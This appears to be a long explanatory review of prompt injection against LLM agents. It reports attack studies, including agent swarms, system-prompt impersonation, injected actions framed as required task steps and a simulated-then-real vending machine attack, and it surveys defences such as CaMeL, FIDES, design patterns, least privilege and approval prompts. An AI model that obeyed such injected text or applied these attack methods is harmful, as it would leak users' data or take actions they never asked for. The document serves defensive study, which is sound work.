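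*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes the strongest attacker so far. It ran 16 agents at once, in eight teams that shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. Each agent had 20 tries per scenario, 320 in total. In each of 100 scenarios, the target model had to ignore a request for a specific tool call unrelated to the user's task. The requests were mostly harmless, because the researchers wanted to measure whether a model takes into account where an instruction comes from, separately from whether it recognises danger.

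With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, these are the shares of scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt, in per cent:

| Target | First 150 attempts | All 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1 | 1 |

The researchers switched off the defences that surround the Gemini models in products, so the figures apply only to the models themselves. A model that makes a harmless unrelated call might still refuse a dangerous one. In a smaller test with AgentDojo's malicious goals and Google's outer defences switched on, a weaker attacker beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios, with 25 queries per scenario. That test changed the goals, attacker, budget and defences together, so it can't show which change mattered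 most.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed in 0.5 per cent of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 would have a probability of 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of succeeding at least once, and 139 attempts would be enough for a better than even chance. If a better defence cut the failure rate to 0.05 per cent, the chance of success within 200 attempts would fall to 9.5 per cent, and the attacker would need about 2,000 attempts to get back to 63 per cent. Each tenfold improvement therefore means that the attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts, which matters much more when someone has to write each attack by hand than when a program writes them.

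Real attempts are not independent, and assuming that they are can make an attacker's estimated chance of success too high or too low. Some targets are harder than others. Suppose that half of all assistants fail in 1 per cent of attempts and the other half never fail. The average failure rate is still 0.5 per cent, but 200 attempts on an assistant picked at random would have only a 43 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

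Jailbreak tests by Bayoumi and colleagues show the size of this effect. A fixed prompt worked for 34.0 per cent of 300 harmful requests to an undefended Qwen model. Ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed for 98 per cent of the requests, but an attacker with ten attempts succeeded for 74.3 per cent. Repeated attempts still raised the attack success rate against the researchers' layered defence from 9.7 to 45.0 per cent.

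Attackers can do better by learning from failed attempts, though this added little in Bayoumi and colleagues' tests. On a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 70 without a defence and 41 with the layered defence. Their attacker was a small model from 2024, which may have been bad at using feedback. *GPT-Red* reports that a stronger attacker did better when it could build on earlier attempts than when it made the same number of independent ones, and that this advantage grew with the number of attempts.

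Kurakin and colleagues' results fit this too. Argon lost 13 of the 100 scenarios in the first 150 attempts. It lost another 21 in the remaining 170, compared with about 13 if the rate had stayed constant. The sample is small, so chance could account for some of the difference.

Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. In Irarrázaval's public experiment, one obvious attack made the assistant suspicious of other emails in the same batch. David C, writing for Britain's cyber security agency, advises developers to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. An estimate such as 63 per cent is therefore only a rough guide, but it shows how a patient attacker can have good odds even when the success rate sounds negligible.

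### The argument that training cannot remove the weakness

The pessimistic argument has three premises: a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, it is useful because it acts on instructions in text, and attackers can keep looking for new attacks indefinitely. If all three hold, training can make successful attacks rarer but can't rule them out.

David C's argument relies mainly on the single stream. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, made the same argument at a security conference in June.

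Developers can mark untrusted text by giving it a channel of its own, such as a separate message role or segment embeddings, but they can't yet force the model to act on the mark. Although the label is hard to forge, an attacker can still imitate a trusted message inside the untrusted one. Nasr and colleagues most often got past the trained defences by impersonating a system prompt.

One objection to the second premise is that models can learn which instructions to follow. Training on ranked instructions teaches them this, and the results for Meta-SecAlign suggest that such training need not make a model much less useful. A summariser that never has to act on an email could, in principle, ignore every instruction in the emails it summarises.

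However, an attack doesn't always have to look like an instruction. Many of the successful attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* presented the attacker's action as a step the user's task required. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon was better than weaker attackers at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the task. An agent has to take facts from the text it reads, including facts about what to do next, so a false fact can redirect it without any conflict between ranked instructions. This seems to be the strongest argument for pessimism, because it would apply even to a model that ranked instructions perfectly.

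The third premise is the easiest for a company to counter directly, by limiting the number of attempts, closing accounts and watching for repeated failures. But these limits apply only to the live system, and an attacker can practise elsewhere. In one of OpenAI's tests, the GPT-Red attacker received a description of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. An attacker who doesn't need a particular victim can also spread attempts over thousands of inboxes.

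Limits still make attacks more expensive, but people disagree about how much that is worth. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary rented hardware should not count as secure in the way encryption is. But a company that loses money to fraud every year might reasonably accept a defence that makes each attack cost more than it earns.

### What a formal proof can and cannot establish

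The best-known impossibility result is by Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)

Here α is the weight of the bad part, which training can make small. When the model reads a prompt *s*, the weights shift towards whichever part was more likely to produce it:

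odds of the bad part = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(s) / P_good(s)

Suppose α is one in a million, and the attacker can write sentences that are each ten times more likely under the bad part. After six sentences the odds are even, and after nine they are a thousand to one in favour of the bad part. If α were a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only three more sentences. Under the theorem's conditions, some prompt can therefore bring out any behaviour with a weight above zero, and the probability rises with the prompt's length.

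The theorem assumes that a model behaves like a mixture of two fixed parts, one good and one bad, and a real model might not. The bad part also has to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt becomes, and the prompt has to fit in the context window. Language models usually give every token some probability above zero, so bad outputs are rarely impossible, but this doesn't mean that a model has a coherent bad part. The theorem establishes that a suitable prompt exists, but not how hard it is to find, and it covers only the model without any filter around it. It fits jailbreaks more naturally than prompt injection, where the injected request may be harmless and the fault lies in obeying the wrong source.

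Kurakin and colleagues cite a different kind of limit. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine jobs for an administrator, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. A model that judges each request separately could approve all three. A system that tracked the whole sequence might avoid this problem.

Neither result proves that prompt injection is unsolvable in practice, and the best-known public statements on the question are predictions. David C writes that "there's a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated" in the way SQL injection has been. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering, which also persist. Both expected defences to reduce the risk.

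### The case for optimism

OpenAI says it wants people to trust an agent with their browser as they would trust a competent, security-aware colleague. Companies give employees email accounts even though employees sometimes fall for scams. By this standard, a model's failure rate has to be low enough for the job, and there is good evidence that failure rates are falling.

*GPT-Red* describes self-play in which the attacker faced a varied group of defenders, so each side had harder opponents to learn from as the other improved. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the resulting attacks, and the model resisted every attack in a fixed set from the public competition. When the attacker could query the model and refine new attacks in the same scenarios, the average success rate was below 4 per cent. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9 per cent of direct injections that imitate a model's own reasoning, up from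 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1.

OpenAI also held back the stronger half of the attacks, and whole types of task, from training to test whether the resistance carried over. GPT-5.6 resisted roughly 50 to 89 per cent of the attacks in these tests, a large improvement. Most of the tests, however, used the same attacker that had supplied the training attacks. A different attack, the handwritten one from *LongPIBench*, succeeded against the model 61 per cent of the time.

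Defenders have some lasting advantages over outsiders. They can read a model's hidden reasoning, train on attacks before criminals find them, and update every copy of a hosted model at once. Kurakin and colleagues found that when a Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker could read the target's reasoning, the share of scenarios that Argon resisted fell from 100 to 92 per cent. A company that keeps this reasoning private can therefore find attacks that outsiders using the same attacker model would miss.

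Better models also make better attackers, so whether models become harder to attack depends on whether defence improves more than attack. When each Gemini model attacked a copy of itself 150 times, the target resisted in 17 per cent of scenarios for 3.6 Flash, 82 for 3.7 Flash, 73 for 3.8 Flash and 87 for Argon. Within this family, defence has improved more than attack. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash do well on ordinary capability tests but resisted almost nothing, so greater capability does not automatically bring resistance. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in only 34 per cent of scenarios against Argon, compared with 73 per cent against a copy of itself, so a product that stays on an old model will become easier to attack as better attackers appear.

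## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

A developer who can't make a model resist every attack can still limit the damage when one works. The developer assumes that an injection will sometimes succeed and uses the ordinary software around the model to control which tools it can use, where data may go and which actions need a person's approval.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

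*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers the rule of thumb that an attacker can steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. If one of the three is missing, the attacker has no data to steal, no way to give the agent instructions or no way to get the data out.

Once the email assistant can read the mailbox, it has access to private correspondence and to messages from anyone. A tool for sending mail also lets it send data out. Even without that tool, a summary can carry data out if the mail program loads images or follows links in it, as EchoLeak showed, so a developer who wants a safe summariser would also have to display its output as plain text. Users who connect tools from different suppliers can easily combine all three abilities themselves, and no single supplier can prevent it.

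Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a broader version of Willison's rule, in which an agent may have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or send data out. This version rules out an assistant that can delete emails but can't send them, which Willison's rule allows. The restriction seems right, since a stranger could make the assistant delete the landlord's notice. Neither version prevents a stranger from making the assistant give its user a false summary.

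An assistant that reads and answers mail has all three abilities by design. Its developer can learn from the rule that there is a problem, but not how to keep the feature.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps all three abilities and controls how data moves between them. It builds on Willison's 2023 dual-LLM design, in which a quarantined model with no tools processes untrusted text so that the privileged model, which has tools, never receives it. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by name. For example, it can have the software display "summary 1" without receiving the summary's text.

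Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL handles such a request:

1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
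2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and attaches tags that can record where they came from and who may read them. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the name and the address. The interpreter records that both values came from the notes, so both are untrusted.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has tags of its own.
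5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the user's settings already mark the address as trusted, the email goes out. If not, the software can ask the user.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. A hidden command to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that wrote it never receives the command. But the attacker can replace Bob's address with their own. The plain dual-LLM design would then send the document to the attacker, since the plan is unchanged and only a value in it is wrong. The check in the last step is meant to catch this substitution.

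The attacker could instead change the document's name so that Bob receives the wrong file. The interpreter would block this only if the file's tags showed that Bob may not read it. Much of CaMeL's protection therefore depends on its policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain them.

### Results on AgentDojo and a harder test

Researchers have tested most of these designs on AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. It pairs each user task with attacker goals planted in data that the agent reads. Code checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

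With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and it blocked every attack of the kind it was designed to stop. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compile these results in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* and report that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The seven-point loss is small compared with the benefit of ruling out a whole class of attack.

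However, AgentDojo suits designs that plan ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 of its 97 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan after seeing some data. They wrote 60 longer tasks that all require replanning and all include a legitimate instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in. The table shows results for GPT-4o, in per cent:

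| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 |
| Tool Filter (the model picks its tools at the start) | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 |
| Progent (rules for each tool call, updated as the agent works) | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT (an initial plan that a second check can revise) | 30.0 | 0.8 |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because it completed no tasks. Li and colleagues also put it at a disadvantage it might not face in a real product by telling the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. CaMeL is designed to ask when a policy can't settle a case. Three members of Li's team also helped create DRIFT, which did best of the four. AgentDojo is close to the best case for planning ahead and AgentDyn is close to the worst, so a product's results will depend on how many of its users' requests the planner can settle before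 reading anything.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software labels data and works out the label of anything computed from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a Microsoft system called FIDES around this idea. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then

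z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the assistant drafts a reply using the landlord's email, which the tenant and the landlord may read, and a bank letter, which only the tenant may read. The draft is untrusted because the email came from outside, and only the tenant may read the draft because it uses the bank letter. FIDES lets the agent send a message if it decided to do so before seeing untrusted text, or if every recipient may read the contents. This draft meets neither condition, so FIDES blocks it. An action such as a payment must meet the first condition.

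CaMeL writes its whole plan at the start, whereas FIDES plans one step at a time. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, which the planner may open if needed. Opening one makes the planner's context untrusted, after which the planner can no longer take consequential actions without breaking the policy.

The planner can often avoid this by limiting the quarantined model to a narrow question. The decision to create a calendar entry, for example, depends only on whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker who manipulates the yes-or-no answer controls one bit, which is too little to carry a new instruction. A policy can therefore allow such answers while blocking free text.

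Against an ordinary GPT-4o agent, 152 of AgentDojo's injections succeeded, but none did once the software enforced the policies. This result depends heavily on how the data was labeled. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted whenever any attack in the benchmark used it, and a real developer has no list of attacks to work from. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

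Enforcement alone made the ordinary agent much less useful. Its completion rate on banking tasks, for example, fell from 98.8 to 37.5 per cent. Hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same kind of enforcement, and with the reasoning model o1 it completed 16 per cent more.

### Six design patterns

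Developers can also use simpler designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes six, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The table applies them to an email assistant.

| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing to the model, which doesn't read it |
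| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any mail | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each email and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get itself wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads the mail and returns values that the planner can't see | Change those values |
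| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change values that no policy checks |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its final reply | Much the same as before, since the pattern targets attacks in the user's prompt |

The stricter patterns rule out more useful tasks. An action selector can open the right settings page for a customer, but it can't summarise a letter. *Design Patterns* argues that a fixed plan would limit an email assistant only slightly, because strangers' emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. The plan does need some flexibility. For instance, if the user wants to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant first has to identify them, so the plan can't specify the recipients or the number of messages in advance.

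A fixed plan gives weaker protection when the user has asked the assistant to send a stranger whatever information the stranger wants. The plan already includes searching the mailbox and sending a reply, so a dishonest stranger doesn't need to add any action to it. Checking the recipient's address doesn't help, because the stranger is the intended recipient. The software would need a rule for which information the stranger may read.

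### From emails to whole computers

These policies work best when a tool's purpose is clear. A "send email" tool, for example, has a recipient that the software can check. An agent that operates a computer by clicking on the screen is harder to control, because a click could log in, delete a file or open a hostile site, depending on what is under the pointer.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting. The planner writes its whole program before any model has seen the screen, with branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie banner or a login page. A quarantined model then looks at the screen, finds buttons and answers the questions that determine which branch runs. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

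Foerster and colleagues say the design retains up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance when allowed five attempts per task. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, the protected system solved 62 in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28 per cent) on the first. Most users would get a result closer to 28 per cent unless the software could reliably pick the best plan. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it consulted the planner again at every step.

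Text on the screen cannot add a step to the program, but false content can still mislead the quarantined model and send the program down the wrong branch, for instance by making an advertisement look like a cookie banner. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but neither method reliably prevented this.

### Least privilege, fixed checks and sandboxes

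Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises one message needs permission to read only that message. If it also has to send a reply, the software can restrict the sending tool to recipients the user has named. This limit holds even if an injection has completely taken over the model.

Progent, one of the systems in the *AgentDyn* table, checks every tool call against rules of this kind, which a language model writes for each task. Its developers report that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test on part of AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, where Progent cut the rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. When they attacked the model that writes the rules, the attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time.

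This is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one adaptive attack, and its mild wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent also cut the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent and required about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a company developing defences of this type, although they state these limits themselves.

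Most defences that restrict an agent's actions have been tested only against fixed attacks. Such tests made model-level defences look stronger than they were. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks and found that some of those that restrict actions still gave real protection. Agents were most vulnerable when the user let the content determine the agent's actions.

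Ordinary code can also check what a model produces. It can reject an answer that should be a number and isn't, strip invisible characters that might conceal data, or remove links to unapproved sites. An attacker's wording can't change the rules this code applies, which helps explain why such a check was the only defence that held in the secret-extraction tests described earlier. But these checks only catch faults that a programmer can define exactly.

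A sandbox is an isolated environment with only the files and network connections that a task needs. *Design Patterns* recommends one for an agent that writes Python code to analyse a database, since the code could otherwise damage other systems or send data to an outside server. The sandbox doesn't make this agent less useful, but data inside it can still leak through the results the agent displays.

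### Human approval and official guidance

Several widely used products rely on human approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code asks the user before running any tool that isn't read-only. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent also ask before certain consequential actions. Approval prompts are much easier to add to an existing product than CaMeL, which requires developers to rebuild the agent.

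Approval works only if people read what they approve. Someone who sees requests all day may start accepting all of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. There is little evidence of it among users of AI agents. Willison cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged, but one tired expert's mistake doesn't show how often users approve harmful actions. Even an attentive user can miss an attack, for instance if the assistant hides private data in a draft using invisible characters.

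Kolluri and colleagues tried to reduce the number of approval requests. Their agent, Prudentia, runs on FIDES but takes the security policies into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted text, which the software then treats as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than earlier designs. It needed none on WASP's web-browsing tasks, but an agent can plan all of those tasks without reading what is on the pages.

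These results count requests and assume that the user would grant them, so they don't measure fatigue or mistakes. Endorsement also makes each mistake more serious, because a user who endorses the to-do list without noticing a hidden eleventh item has authorised that item too.

Kolluri and colleagues make a good point about how researchers measure cost. Earlier studies gave the defended agent no approvals and compared it with an undefended agent that could act freely. In practice, a company would probably make the undefended agent ask before every consequential action. A fairer comparison would be

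completion rate at k = share of tasks finished with at most k approvals

with the same *k* for both agents. By this measure, even basic information-flow control can save work, because the software asks only when it can't confirm that an action complies with the policy.

Official guidance recommends several of these measures. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, has ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language model applications in every edition of its list since 2023, as Damianakis and Psounis note. The 2025 edition recommends least privilege and human approval for high-risk actions, along with filtering and adversarial testing. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that designers assume injections can succeed. One possible response it lists is to use several models with different permissions.

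### Harm without a forbidden action

All of these designs control actions and the movement of data, so they do little about an attack that changes neither. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. One of the emails contains an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The agent reads the right emails and sends the result to the right person, so every step complies with the policy even though the colleague receives an empty summary.

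The email assistant could omit the landlord's deadline in the same way. A travel agent could recommend a hotel because the hotel's description contained an instruction to do so. CaMeL's stated goals explicitly exclude preventing such harms. A stricter policy could require the contents of every message to come from trusted sources, but then the assistant could never summarise a stranger's email.

Information can also leak without moving through any value the software tracks. If a program takes a step only when a private document contains a certain word, anyone who can see whether the step happened learns something about the document. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated leaks of this general kind in CaMeL.

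Most of these systems treat the user as trusted, so they don't block a jailbreak by the user. If a user disguises a request for a threatening letter, CaMeL's privileged model receives it as a trusted instruction, and writing a letter for the user to read requires no forbidden tool. Refusal training and classifiers have to stop it. An action selector would also stop it, but only because a product limited to choosing actions from a list can't write letters.
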